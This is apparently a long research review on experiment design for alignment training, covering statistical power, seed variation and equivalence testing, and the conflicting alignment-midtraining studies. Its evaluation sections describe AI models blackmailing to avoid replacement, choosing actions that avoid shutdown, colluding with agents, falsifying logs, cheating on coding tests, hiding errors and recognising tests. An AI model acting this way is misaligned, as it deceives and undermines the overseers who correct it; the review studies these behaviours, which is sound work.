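A model can also succeed at a task without using the rule it was supposed to learn. Baines and colleagues saw this with Python 4, an invented version of Python in which, for example, every line ends with two semicolons. They midtrained three models on documents that described the whole language, then fine-tuned the models on up to 1,024 examples, about nine tenths of them Python 4 programs. The programs used four of the language's unusual rules and never used four others, which included writing AND and OR in capital letters and using an @ operator to multiply matrices.

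After fine-tuning, the models solved more problems, including problems whose reference solutions used the four undemonstrated rules. When the researchers examined the programs, they found that almost all of the successes on those problems were workarounds, such as multiplying two matrices with nested lists instead of the @ operator. These successes were therefore little evidence that the models had learned to apply the rules. The researchers also wrote problems that each required one particular rule, and the table shows how often the midtrained models used the undemonstrated rules on these.

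| Fine-tuning examples | 12 billion parameters | 31 billion | 110 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% | 75% |
| 256 | 25% | 59% | 68% |
| 1,024 | 9% | 24% | 50% |

Use of the undemonstrated rules fell while success on the problems rose. Baines and colleagues conclude that midtraining followed by fine-tuning did not generalise to these rules. Their control results suggest a milder reading. Models that had not read the documents used the rules at most about 1% of the time, while the largest midtrained model still used them half the time after 1,024 examples. The documents had clearly taught the rules, and fine-tuning on programs that never used them then reduced their use.

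For the same reason, the team with the mistake-admitting rule should count admissions directly, as well as counting the errors that remain hidden.

Drawing on their own false starts, Baines and colleagues also recommend checking what a model prefers before any value training, because a strong existing preference can hide the effect of the training. In Dispatch, they set the crews' prices so that the control model chose the Charter's crew and the cheapest crew about equally often, which left room for the choice to shift in either direction. They later adjusted the prices to measure how strongly a model held to the Charter.

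They also recommend checking that the test can separate the competing motives. In their first version of Dispatch, the Charter sometimes left several crews to choose from, and models chose the cheapest, which either motive could explain. They discovered this only by testing a midtrained model, and now suggest planning simple tests of easy cases in advance. They also suggest a trial run on a public chat model, a step they skipped and lost staff time and computing as a result.

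The main motive competing with the rule about admitting mistakes is probably the wish to hand over work that looks finished. The team could give the 200 tasks to an untrained model twice, once with instructions to report every error and once with instructions to impress the client. If both sets of instructions lead to the same answer on a task, that task can't show which motive the trained model has.

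## When does "no difference" count as evidence of no effect?

Suppose the trained model and the comparison model both leave 60 errors hidden, on a test that a positive control has shown to work. The team runs a significance test to get the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05. A tie has a p-value of 1, the highest possible, so the team may want to write that the training had no effect.

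Medical researchers so often mistook a lack of significant difference for evidence of no effect that Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, asked them to stop calling such trials "negative". In one trial comparing two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. This left a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference they cared about was real. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates 20 percentage points apart. Similarly, only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant benefit, so doctors were slow to recognise that the drugs worked. Together, the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%.

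Power is the probability that an experiment will find a significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. If training really cuts hidden errors from 60 to 50 in 200 tasks, a comparison of two models on that many tasks has a power of only about 20%. A non-significant result is therefore likely whether or not the training worked.

A confidence interval shows which true differences are reasonably compatible with the data. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true difference in 95% of repeated experiments. For 60 hidden errors against 60, it runs from about 18 fewer to 18 more. Whether that is narrow enough depends on the smallest effect of interest, the smallest improvement that would matter in practice. If 10 fewer hidden errors would matter to the team, the tie hasn't ruled out an improvement of that size.

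### Many answers from one model

Testing on 20,000 tasks would narrow the interval from ±18 errors per 200 tasks to about ±2. But the interval would still describe only the two models tested. The team wants to know what the training does in general, and the same training with a different seed would have produced a different model.

*Learning When to Withdraw* (Abouzahra, 2026) states this limit unusually clearly. Abouzahra trained versions of a small Qwen model to suspend a planned action, such as a purchase, when the evidence for it fails or someone revokes permission. Two versions had the same training data and the same checklist in their instructions, but only one checklist had a name. The version with the named checklist agreed with the correct policy 3.9 percentage points more often on 100 held-out scenarios (95% interval 1.1 to 6.6).

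It would be surprising if a name made that much difference. Abouzahra trained each version only once, so the interval covers variation between scenarios but not between training runs. Abouzahra therefore does not claim that the name helps or that the two versions are equivalent.

The unit of analysis in a value-training experiment is the training run, so ten checkpoints from one run still count as one run. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats checkpoints from the same run as repeated measurements of that run and uses wider error estimates to account for the correlation between them.

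### How much do seeds matter?

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent several weeks comparing datasets for teaching models to reason in Greek. Then they trained one version three times, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point range was larger than the data and recipe effects they had been interpreting, and they withdrew five conclusions.

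The same three runs varied by very different amounts on other measures. The models reasoned in Greek every time, but the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. A team therefore can't use another test to estimate seed variation, even one run on the same models. Three runs also give only a rough estimate. The standard deviation of the Greek scores was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

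Safety scores also vary with the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an extreme case in which identical fine-tuning of a small Llama model gave harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each, two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds and three with only one. A single-seed experiment could have reported either outcome for those three. But results may differ less between seeds than these counts suggest. For Llama 3.1 70B, the effect was 1.0 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.1 with the other, and only the second was significant.

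Testing each run on more tasks can't remove the variation that comes from training. Suppose the share of tasks with a hidden error averages 30% across runs, each run is scored on a separate sample of 200 tasks, and the scores have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The choice of tasks contributes a standard deviation of about 3.2 points and training contributes about 7.3, since the squares of the two add up to the square of 8. Using 20,000 tasks per run would reduce the total only from 8 points to 7.3.

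An interval that ignores variation between runs can be badly misleading. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) reports simulations in which results depended heavily on the random seed. 95% intervals that accounted only for the choice of test items contained the true difference about 53% of the time. Adding runs didn't help if the calculation still ignored the variation between them.

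The number of runs needed to detect a difference rises quickly as the difference gets smaller. For 80% power, each arm needs roughly

n = 16 × (σ/Δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, works this out for a standard deviation of about 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per arm, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 99. Few teams can afford 99 runs, so an experiment that finds no significant difference has often left a small benefit quite possible.

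### Testing for equivalence

To claim that there is no useful effect, the team needs to show that any effect is too small for it to care about. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains a standard method called two one-sided tests. The researcher first chooses a margin, δ, usually the smallest effect of interest, then tests whether the data rule out a benefit of δ or more and whether they rule out a harm of δ or more. If the data rule out both, the researcher can conclude that the two treatments are equivalent within that margin.

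Suppose the team with the mistake-admitting rule trains n models in each arm. It considers the training worthwhile only if it cuts the share of tasks with a hidden error by at least 10 percentage points, so δ is 10. Both arms average 30%, and the standard deviation between runs is 8 points in each. With D as the observed benefit and s as the standard deviation, the two test statistics are

(D + δ) / (s√(2/n)) and (D − δ) / (s√(2/n)).

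The first must be above t and the second below −t. Here t is the 95th percentile of Student's t distribution with 2(n − 1) degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from a few runs. The same decision follows from checking whether the 90% confidence interval

D ± t × s × √(2/n)

lies entirely between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each end corresponds to a separate test at the 5% level.

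With four runs per arm, t is 1.943 and the interval is 0 ± 1.943 × 8 × √(2/4), or about ±11.0. The interval extends past the 10-point margin on both sides, so the result is inconclusive even though the averages are identical. With eight runs per arm, t is 1.761 and the interval is about ±7.0, which supports equivalence within 10 points.

Real averages will rarely match exactly, even when the training does nothing. With eight runs, the interval stays within the margin only if the observed difference is at most 3 points. The last column of the table shows roughly how often an experiment would support equivalence if the true effect were zero.

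| Runs per arm | 90% interval if the averages are equal | Supports equivalence within 10 points? | Chance of success if there is no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±23.4 | No | 3% |
| 4 | ±11.0 | No | 10% |
| 8 | ±7.0 | Yes | 53% |
| 12 | ±5.6 | Yes | 80% |

Knopov and Shvai calculated the first and last of these chances for an image-recognition experiment with the same ratio of standard deviation to margin. The researchers in that experiment trained each method twice, so they had almost no chance of showing equivalence. Fewer runs can be enough when a measure barely varies. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) used three seeds per method to show that two model designs had the same prediction loss to within 0.01, but behavioural scores are usually noisier than prediction loss.

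A team deciding whether to drop a treatment may not need both tests. Suppose the trained arm in the four-run experiment hides errors at a rate 5 points higher than the comparison arm. The 90% interval for the benefit then runs from about −16 to 6 points. The team can't call the arms equivalent, because the training may have done serious harm, but it can rule out a benefit of 10 points. Lakens allows using only the test for a benefit when the prediction concerns one direction.

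The method can also show that a real effect is too small to matter. If the 95% interval for the benefit runs from 1 to 5 points, the training probably helps, but by less than the team's margin. With a significance test alone, the team would have counted this as a success.

Whether a result counts as evidence of no effect depends on the margin. With four runs per arm and equal averages, the team could turn its inconclusive result into equivalence by widening the margin from 10 points to 12, so it should fix the margin before seeing the results. Lakens suggests that researchers with no other basis for a margin can use the smallest effect their resources let them study. That is honest if they report it, but a team with two runs per arm could then rule out only very large effects. For value training, the cost of the extra data and any loss of ability are a better basis for the margin.

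As Lakens points out, a finding of equivalence also applies only to the particular manipulation and measure used. For example, two arms would easily pass an equivalence test if someone had accidentally trained the models on an empty file.

### Bayes factors need a prediction

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. For a negative result, it is the probability of the data if there is no effect, divided by their probability if the effect is as predicted. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds, as in the earlier calculation about blame.

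The second hypothesis has to specify how large the effect should be. "The training helps" isn't enough, because a benefit of half a point and a benefit of 20 points predict very different results. The table shows the Bayes factors when both arms have the same average, assuming a known standard deviation of 8 points between runs.

| Predicted benefit | Four runs per arm | Eight runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
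| 2 points | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 points | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 points | 4.8 | 23 |
| About 10 points, with a standard deviation of 5 | 3.2 | 5.4 |

With eight runs, the tie is strong evidence against a benefit of exactly 10 points but hardly any evidence against a benefit of 2. The last row describes a team that expects a benefit of about 10 points but isn't sure. The tie is weaker evidence against this team's hypothesis, because a vaguer prediction allows for smaller effects.

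An equivalence test and a Bayes factor can therefore seem to conflict. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, analysed an invented trial of meditation for back pain with 664 patients. The groups differed by about 2 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, which was not significant. An equivalence test ruled out differences of 9 millimetres, the smallest that patients notice. But the Bayes factor was only 2.95, which is weak evidence for no effect. The predicted effect was based on studies of similar therapies and was loose enough to include small benefits. The data made a noticeable benefit unlikely but did not show that the benefit was zero.

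An equivalence test is usually more useful than a Bayes factor for deciding whether to keep a treatment, because teams can more easily agree on how large an effect would matter than on how large an effect they expected. A Bayes factor is better for testing a theory that makes a definite prediction, such as a dose-response curve fitted to earlier runs.

### Many tests at once

A team that runs a dozen evaluations risks the same false alarms as one that searches through side measurements. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With five tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.01 to count as significant.

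This correction protects against false successes, but it also makes real effects harder to detect. With a standard deviation of 8 points, detecting a 10-point benefit with 80% power takes about 10 runs per arm for one test and about 15 when the team corrects for five tests. Finding nothing significant after correcting for many tests is therefore not enough to show that the training failed.

If the team claims that the training has no useful effect on any of five evaluations, its equivalence tests don't need a stricter threshold, because all five must pass. But the claim is hard to support. If each test independently has an 80% chance of passing, all five will pass only 33% of the time. If the team instead reports whichever evaluation shows equivalence, it does need a stricter threshold.

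### Averages that hide opposite changes

Combining evaluations into one score avoids some of these problems but can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose the comparison model hides 30 errors in spreadsheets and 30 in code, and the trained model hides 15 in spreadsheets and 45 in code. Both totals are 60, and with enough runs the team could show that the totals are equivalent, but it would be wrong to conclude that the rule had no effect.

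Abouzahra found a case in which an improved average hid a failure. On one set of held-out scenarios, training raised overall agreement with the correct policy from 54% to between 77% and 83%. The policy also forbids carrying out certain pairs of actions in full and requires the model to limit the second action. The untrained model did this correctly in 15 of 21 test cases, while three of the four trained versions did it at most once and the fourth did it six times. Neither training set contained any examples of this rule. The comparison is imperfect because the untrained model ran in a more compressed form, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large drop.

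In the same experiment, expanding the training set improved results on one part of the policy and worsened them on another. The version trained on the original set wrongly withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had enough support, while versions trained on the expanded set withdrew at most one. On another rule, the original version correctly kept 12 of 18 actions with independent permission, while the expanded versions kept only 6 to 9. Because versions with equivalent totals can still differ on individual clauses of a specification, a team should report results for each clause and do enough runs to test each one.

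Averages across runs can mislead in a similar way. The three Greek models averaged 73.8, but none of them scored close to that. If training occasionally fails outright, the team should show every run, because the average and standard deviation describe such results poorly.

### Dose effects that disappear

A few noisy points can produce an apparent dose-response curve by chance, even when the treatment has no effect. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small language models on invented worlds in which one variable raises another, although the two are negatively correlated. In ten worlds, the models seemed to get the direction of the effect wrong more often when the misleading correlation was stronger. In fifty worlds, the correlation's strength averaged 0.77 where the model was wrong and 0.73 where it was right, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). Xun describes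 the dose effect as unconfirmed, which is right, because a p-value of 0.14 doesn't show that the effect is absent.

Part of the trouble was noise in the test. Xun calculated that even a perfect reader of the evidence would get the direction wrong in 26% of worlds, because each question came with only a few randomly drawn examples. Averaging over eight sets of examples reduced this to 9%. The main finding replicated much better. Models that saw both misleading correlations and the results of interventions reversed the direction in 19, 18 and 19 of the 50 worlds with three seeds.

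Xun's extra worlds were additional test cases, but a dose curve for value training also needs more training runs. Suppose the team trains one model at each of three doses and the training has no effect. The scores will still rise with each dose one time in six by chance. If the standard deviation between runs is 8 points, the model with the highest dose will score at least 10 points higher than the one with the lowest almost one time in five.

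## What do the conflicting results on alignment midtraining show?

Two teams trained models on documents from the same dataset and reported apparently opposite results. The documents describe AIs facing dilemmas, some choosing well and some badly. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., January 2026) found that the examples of good choices made a small model much less likely to choose harmful actions. In March, OpenAI trained a larger model on the documents, trained it to reason, and found no consistent benefit in conversations or in tasks where the model acts as an agent.

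### The original experiment

Tice and colleagues tested an idea called self-fulfilling misalignment: a model trained on many accounts of AIs deceiving people or seizing power may learn to predict that AIs behave that way, and then do so itself. To measure this, the researchers had Claude write 4,174 questions, each describing a dilemma and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The misaligned action always has some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown.

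Claude based 2,671 of the questions on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 on a textbook. For each article question, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents imitate news reports, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots. The researchers generated no documents for the textbook questions, so a model's answers to those show whether what it learned from the documents carries over to new dilemmas.

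They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One model got only ordinary text. Two others also got aligned or misaligned documents, which made up about 1% of their data. For a fourth, the researchers removed nearly all discussion of AI from the ordinary text.

| Training text | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
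|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus aligned documents | 9% | 6% |
| Ordinary plus misaligned documents | 51% | 40% |

The researchers presented every question in both orders, so a model that guessed or always picked the first option would score 50%. The ordinary model's 45% is therefore closer to having no preference than to having a bad one, and the 51% after misaligned documents is about what guessing would produce. The 9% after aligned documents is much harder to explain by guessing or lost ability. The model trained on those documents did lose some ability, averaging 45% instead of 49% on seven general tests after post-training, but that loss would move its answers towards 50% rather than 9%.

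Next, the researchers post-trained every model the same way, first on about two million example conversations, 150,000 of them about safety, and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They also tried adding the documents only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it. The table shows misaligned answers to the article questions before and after post-training.

| When the model read the documents | Aligned documents | Misaligned documents |
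|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 9%, then 13% | 51%, then 27% |
| Midtraining only | 6%, then 24% | 67%, then 45% |
| Short extra stage at the end | 1%, then 15% | 74%, then 46% |

The model without documents went from 45% to 35%. When the documents were included throughout training, the advantage of the aligned ones over no documents shrank from 36 percentage points to 22. When they were included only in midtraining, which is closest to what OpenAI tried, it shrank from 39 points to 11. The effect persisted in both cases, but the midtraining-only version lost almost three quarters of it, even with fairly light post-training. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the published error bars reflect only variation in prompt wording, so the differences between rows are uncertain.

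### OpenAI's follow-up

OpenAI started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model it released in 2025. It trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misaligned ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. OpenAI left out safety training to study the effect of the documents alone.

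The researchers tested the models in three ways, which differed in how closely they resembled the documents. On the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained on aligned documents scored best and the one trained on misaligned documents scored worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models also scored much higher than the original ones, which left less room for improvement.

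Of the seven chat tests that came next, one continued real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to draw out deception, and another gave the model a reason to blackmail someone who planned to replace it. The model trained on aligned documents and the model trained on misaligned ones scored about the same on five of the seven. The aligned-document model did better on blackmail, but the misaligned-document model did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both scored at least as well on every chat test as the model trained on neither set of documents.

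In the agentic tests, models could secretly break rules or cheat on coding problems that had no honest solution. The model trained on aligned documents did best on the tests for colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, but worst on one that involved checking long documents. The three models' average scores across all these tests did not differ significantly.

### Were the original questions too close to the documents?

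The two studies share only one kind of test, multiple-choice questions about AI dilemmas, and their results on it agree. Both found that the documents changed the answers and that some of the change survived post-training. They conflict on whether those answers predict anything about behaviour elsewhere.

There is good reason for doubt, because a model that has read 2,800 accounts of AIs handling a dilemma well is unusually well prepared for a question about that dilemma. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity between documents and questions may be the main reason their documents worked better than other texts they tried. The results on the textbook questions partly address the objection. Misaligned answers to those questions fell from 40% to 6% without any matching documents, so the model had not just memorised particular cases. But the textbook questions had the same format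 and author as the other questions and covered much the same subject matter, so the results show only that the training carried over to new dilemmas of a familiar kind.

The questions may also measure a model's expectations more than its conduct, since the researchers describe them as showing how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. In the terms used earlier for manipulation checks, a good score is evidence that the model applies what it read to new cases, not just recalls it, but not that it would choose the same action while running a company's email.

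Tice and colleagues checked that the questions respond to real differences between models. GPT-5.2 gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful advice also did worse on the questions. The test can therefore detect a misaligned model, but a good score doesn't guarantee that a model is aligned.

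The original paper also reports a negative result. The researchers fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, which tends to make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. All four became misaligned, and the aligned documents gave no consistent protection. On a standard personality questionnaire, the documents hardly affected traits such as openness and agreeableness. They lowered Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of that effect.

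The original paper already contained signs that the effect was narrow, and OpenAI's results at greater distances fit them well. Documents can have broader effects, though. In the later quarantine experiments, O'Brien and colleagues included documents that showed AIs going rogue or helping malicious users. These documents had no particular focus on risky advice, but they still reduced the misalignment that a 120-billion-parameter model learned from it. The researchers had designed them, unlike the January ones, to change how later training generalised. Even so, a simple instruction in the fine-tuning prompts worked at least as well.

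### Which explanations does OpenAI's design exclude?

The seven conditions for a positive result help show how much OpenAI's negative result establishes. One of them, a sound specification, hardly applies because Tice and colleagues generated the documents from test questions, not from a statement of values. The result could therefore count only against this way of shaping a model's expectations about AIs, not against any constitution or model spec.

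The multiple-choice results make a complete failure of the data or the training unlikely. If OpenAI had loaded the wrong files, or the documents had been too garbled to teach anything, the three models would probably not have ranked in the expected order. The models did equally well on difficult science questions and programming contests, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the result either.

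Better documents, or more of them, might still have worked. OpenAI tried only this collection of imagined scenarios and suggests testing others, including texts about a model's own specification and demonstrations of good behaviour. It also acknowledges that 340 million tokens may be too few. Passing the multiple-choice check doesn't show that the dose was large enough, because a model can learn a narrow lesson almost completely before its broader behaviour begins to change. Since each arm used only one dose, the results can't show whether the chat and agentic scores had levelled off or had yet to move.

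Later training is the hardest condition to assess. OpenAI left out safety training, so such training can't have hidden the effect of the documents, but including it might have brought the effect out. Li and colleagues found that midtraining changes what a model learns from later examples of good behaviour, and OpenAI's models weren't trained on examples chosen to demonstrate good behaviour. Baines and colleagues likewise used practice assignments to bring out the charter's influence in their Dispatch experiments. OpenAI notes that safety training could have strengthened or weakened the effect, but its experiment can't show which.

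OpenAI's summary attributes part of the result to fading, stating that effects close to the documents tend to disappear after reasoning training. But in its detailed results, the multiple-choice gaps were still clear after reasoning training, and they shrank as the questions became less similar to the documents. OpenAI did not report chat or agentic scores from before reasoning training, so the broader benefit may have existed and then vanished, or it may never have existed. Anthropic found that the benefits of its constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but this doesn't show which happened, because that reinforcement learning also rewarded harmlessness.

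Geodesic Research, the group behind the January paper, has since begun experiments that address part of this gap. It is putting large open models through midtraining, supervised fine-tuning, and then reinforcement learning on agentic tasks.

The chat tests could probably detect an improvement. Scores on all of them except blackmail rose during reinforcement learning, which served as an accidental positive control. The blackmail test did distinguish between the models. There is less evidence that the agentic tests, where trends varied from test to test, could detect an improvement. OpenAI included no treatment already known to improve agentic behaviour, so these tests could have missed a weak effect.

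The remaining explanation is chance, which OpenAI doesn't list among the study's limitations. Each of the three arms had one training run. OpenAI also didn't set a smallest effect of interest, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the models were equivalent. A modest benefit or harm on agentic tasks remains quite possible.

### Did any discussion of alignment help?

Surprisingly, misaligned documents sometimes made the model behave better than no documents. OpenAI suggests that training on stories about alignment failures, however they end, makes the subject more salient to the model. The model may then learn good behaviour faster in later training.

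The comparison between arms gives some evidence that the AI's choices in the documents were not the main influence on the models. The aligned and misaligned documents cover similar dilemmas and differ mainly in what the AI chooses. If that choice mattered most, the two document-trained models should have scored on opposite sides of the model without documents. On the chat tests, they mostly scored on the same side. Tice and colleagues had seen a similar result when they added misaligned documents throughout training. After post-training, that model gave misaligned answers 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the model without documents.

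Two other results from the same paper count against a simple version of the hypothesis. When the misaligned documents appeared only in midtraining, as in OpenAI's experiment, the model after post-training was still worse, at 45%, than the model trained without the documents. And removing nearly all discussion of AI from the training text reduced misaligned answers, when the hypothesis would predict an increase. A defender could reply that removing ordinary web text about AI is a poor test because such text seldom works through a dilemma in detail. That reply is fair, but it narrows the claim from any discussion of alignment to a particular kind.

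It is also unclear where the good behaviour would have come from in OpenAI's experiment, since the later training rewarded correct answers in mathematics, coding and question answering. At least three other explanations fit the chat results:

- The extra training helped whatever the documents were about. OpenAI had no arm that read 340 million tokens of unrelated text, so it couldn't separate the subject of the documents from the additional reading.
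- The documents taught the models to recognise tests. Many describe AIs under observation, and a model that notices it is being tested may behave better for that reason. OpenAI raises this possibility itself.
- The misaligned documents conveyed disapproval. One that OpenAI prints is a news feature about an AI monitor that stays silent about a security flaw, and it treats the silence as a problem for safety researchers to solve. A model could learn from it that monitors ought to speak up.

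Chance could explain why the model without documents came last on all seven chat tests. All seven tests measured the same three models, so a training run that happened to turn out slightly worse could come last on every one. Suppose the documents made no difference and each model was equally likely to come last on any test. The model without documents would then come last on all seven once in 2,187 experiments if the tests were independent, but one time in three in the extreme case where the tests always rank the models alike. The salience hypothesis is worth testing, but three runs are weak evidence for it.

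### Google DeepMind's failed weeks

OpenAI presented its result as early and remained optimistic about other kinds of midtraining. Google DeepMind's experience shows why that was reasonable, since its researchers' midtraining failed for weeks before they got a version to work.

Part of the trouble came from the model they midtrained first, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had already learned to hold conversations. They suspect that training on millions of tokens of documents made it lose some of that ability. The damage also made their test results harder to interpret, because a model that has lost tool skills can appear to be refusing. Midtraining a pretrained model and teaching it to chat afterwards seemed to help.

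They also changed how they wrote the documents. Before generating each one, they decided which trait it should show, how Gemini would show it, and how a reader would learn why Gemini acted that way. They had the generating model critique its drafts and rewrite them, preferably from scratch. They banned text that read like corporate propaganda and the recurring plot in which a critic suddenly realises that Gemini was right. In the end, midtraining improved results on most of the four safety tests and often added to the gains from demonstration fine-tuning.

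OpenAI's failure had different symptoms from DeepMind's, so we can't conclude that OpenAI only needed to persist. OpenAI's models kept their abilities, and it had already started from a pretrained model, so DeepMind's most obvious fix, changing the starting point, was not available to it. Better documents or a later stage of demonstrations might have helped. DeepMind changed both the documents and the starting point without testing most of the changes separately, so we can't tell from its success which change OpenAI should try first.

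The DeepMind researchers also arrived at their successful method through a search, using one of their four tests, the automated audit, to guide improvements. They chose the audit because its adaptive questions made overfitting less likely than with the other tests. Even so, a team that keeps adjusting its training until an audit score rises will tend to keep some changes that helped only by luck. The gains on the other three tests are therefore better evidence than the gain on the audit. Rerunning the final recipe with new seeds and a test nobody had used during development would provide better evidence still.

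### Novels and plain statements

The Hyperstition project tried to use fiction to give AI models better role models. Aaron's *Silicon Morality Plays* presents its first collection, 5,000 AI-written novels that retell well-known plots with a helpful AI added. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a supportive AI companion who doesn't turn evil. The project borrowed its plots because the models writing the novels were bad at ending stories at the right point.

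The second planned collection was a set of stories about a benevolent, angel-like being that keeps to Anthropic's constitution under pressure. The being would have a name absent from models' training data, so that it carried no associations from science fiction. Researchers could then tell a trained model that it was one of these beings. Aaron did not really expect this to work but thought it was easy enough to try.

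Tice and colleagues tested both kinds of story in midtraining, using 881 million tokens of retold novels and 346 million tokens of stories about the unfamiliar being. Both reduced misaligned answers much less than the roughly 500 million tokens of scenario documents did. Too few tokens can't explain the novels' weaker effect, since they had more than the scenario documents. But each novel averaged about 169,000 tokens, most of them presumably not about an AI's behavior. The scenario documents were short, and almost every paragraph was about what an AI did and why.

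The researchers favour density as the explanation, but they recognise that closeness to the test is another. The scenario documents concerned the same high-stakes dilemmas as the questions, while the stories mostly concerned everyday kindness. The researchers also suspect that a model with 6.9 billion parameters may be too small to generalise from everyday kindness to those dilemmas. Separating these explanations would require stories and plain documents about the same dilemmas, which the researchers suggest as a next step.

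One apparent success for the stories is also hard to interpret. A model that had read about the unfamiliar being, and was told it was such a being, gave fewer misaligned answers than the model trained on ordinary text. But the researchers had also removed discussion of AI from the story-trained model's other data, and that step alone cut misaligned answers from 45% to 31%. It would be fairer to compare the story-trained model with the one trained on filtered data without the stories.

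Tice and colleagues' negative result with stories is weak evidence against fiction in general, because they used a small model and tested it with questions unlike anything in the plots. Anthropic had good results with stories about admirable AIs. A team whose stories fail should check how much of the text concerns the intended behaviour before giving up on stories.

The table sets out how far each body of evidence goes.

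| Evidence | What it supports | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Pretraining*, scenario documents | Documents about well-behaved AIs changed a small model's answers to similar dilemmas, and part of the change survived post-training | Whether the model would behave better in conversation or with tools, or how much results vary between training runs |
| OpenAI's follow-up | The same kind of documents also changed a larger model's answers to similar dilemmas, with no consistent benefit on chat or agentic tests | Whether other documents, a larger dose or later demonstrations would work, whether a modest benefit exists, or whether any specification is sound |
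| Google DeepMind's midtraining | A team can turn a failing method into a useful one by changing the documents and the starting model | Which change mattered, or whether the same changes would have rescued OpenAI's experiment |
| Hyperstition's stories | Two collections of stories did less for a small model than dense documents about the tested dilemmas | Whether the cause was the fictional form, the low density, the subject matter or the size of the model |

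## How can an experiment be planned so that a negative answer counts?

OpenAI's experiment left open whether a larger dose, later demonstrations or more training runs would have changed its result. Researchers in other fields also tend to raise such questions only after a disappointing result. In *Dividing by Zero*, Hill, Corey and Jacob note that education researchers often explain null results by factors they happened to notice while delivering or watching a programme. Hill and her colleagues examined a failed training programme for mathematics teachers more systematically, but several explanations remained, including competing district priorities and a poor fit with what the teachers needed.

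In *A Framework for Learning from Null Results* (2019), Jacob and colleagues suggest that researchers ask, before a study starts, what they would want to know if it found no effect. The following experiment is planned this way. The experiment, its thresholds and its results are all invented.

### The question and the answer that would count against it

The team with the mistake-admitting rule is deciding whether to spend several months adding reasons to every rule in a long specification. It first wants to test on that one rule whether a specification that explains why an assistant should admit mistakes works better than one of the same length that only states the rule.

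The hypothesis is that models trained on the reasons will hide errors in a smaller share of the 200 original tasks than models trained on the rules alone. It applies only to one open model with about 30 billion parameters, one method of writing documents, and behaviour after ordinary chat training.

The team sets the smallest effect of interest at 10 percentage points, because a smaller gain would not justify months of rewriting. Jacob and colleagues stress that this judgement depends on cost. Free glasses raised test scores by less than smaller classes did, but they cost about $7 a pupil, compared with over $2,000 a pupil each year for the smaller classes. If somebody had already written the reasons, a gain of 3 points would be worth having, but detecting it would take about 114 runs per arm, assuming a standard deviation of 8 points between runs.

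A 10-point gain also has to be possible. Jacob and colleagues give the example of training teachers to raise pupils' scores. An improvement of one standard deviation in teaching practice goes with a gain of about 0.10 standard deviations in achievement, and most programmes improve practice by 0.1 to 0.6 standard deviations. Pupils could therefore gain at most about 0.06 standard deviations, which few trials could detect.

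To make a similar estimate, the team asks the untrained model to review its finished work. If the model finds 40 of its 60 hidden errors, better habits could lower the share of tasks with a hidden error from 30% to about 10%, which leaves room for a 10-point advantage. If it finds only 12, even perfect habits would lower that share by about 6 points, so the team needs tasks whose errors are easier to find.

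The team also writes down that the result would count against the hypothesis if every check on the experiment passes and the 90% confidence interval for the advantage of reasons over rules lies entirely below 10 points.

### Four arms

| Arm | Documents | Extra fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Written from the rule and the reasons for it | None |
| Rules | Written from the rule and detailed subrules of the same length | None |
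| Unrelated | Similar synthetic documents on other subjects | None |
| Demonstrations | The unrelated documents | 400 examples of an assistant finding and reporting its own errors |

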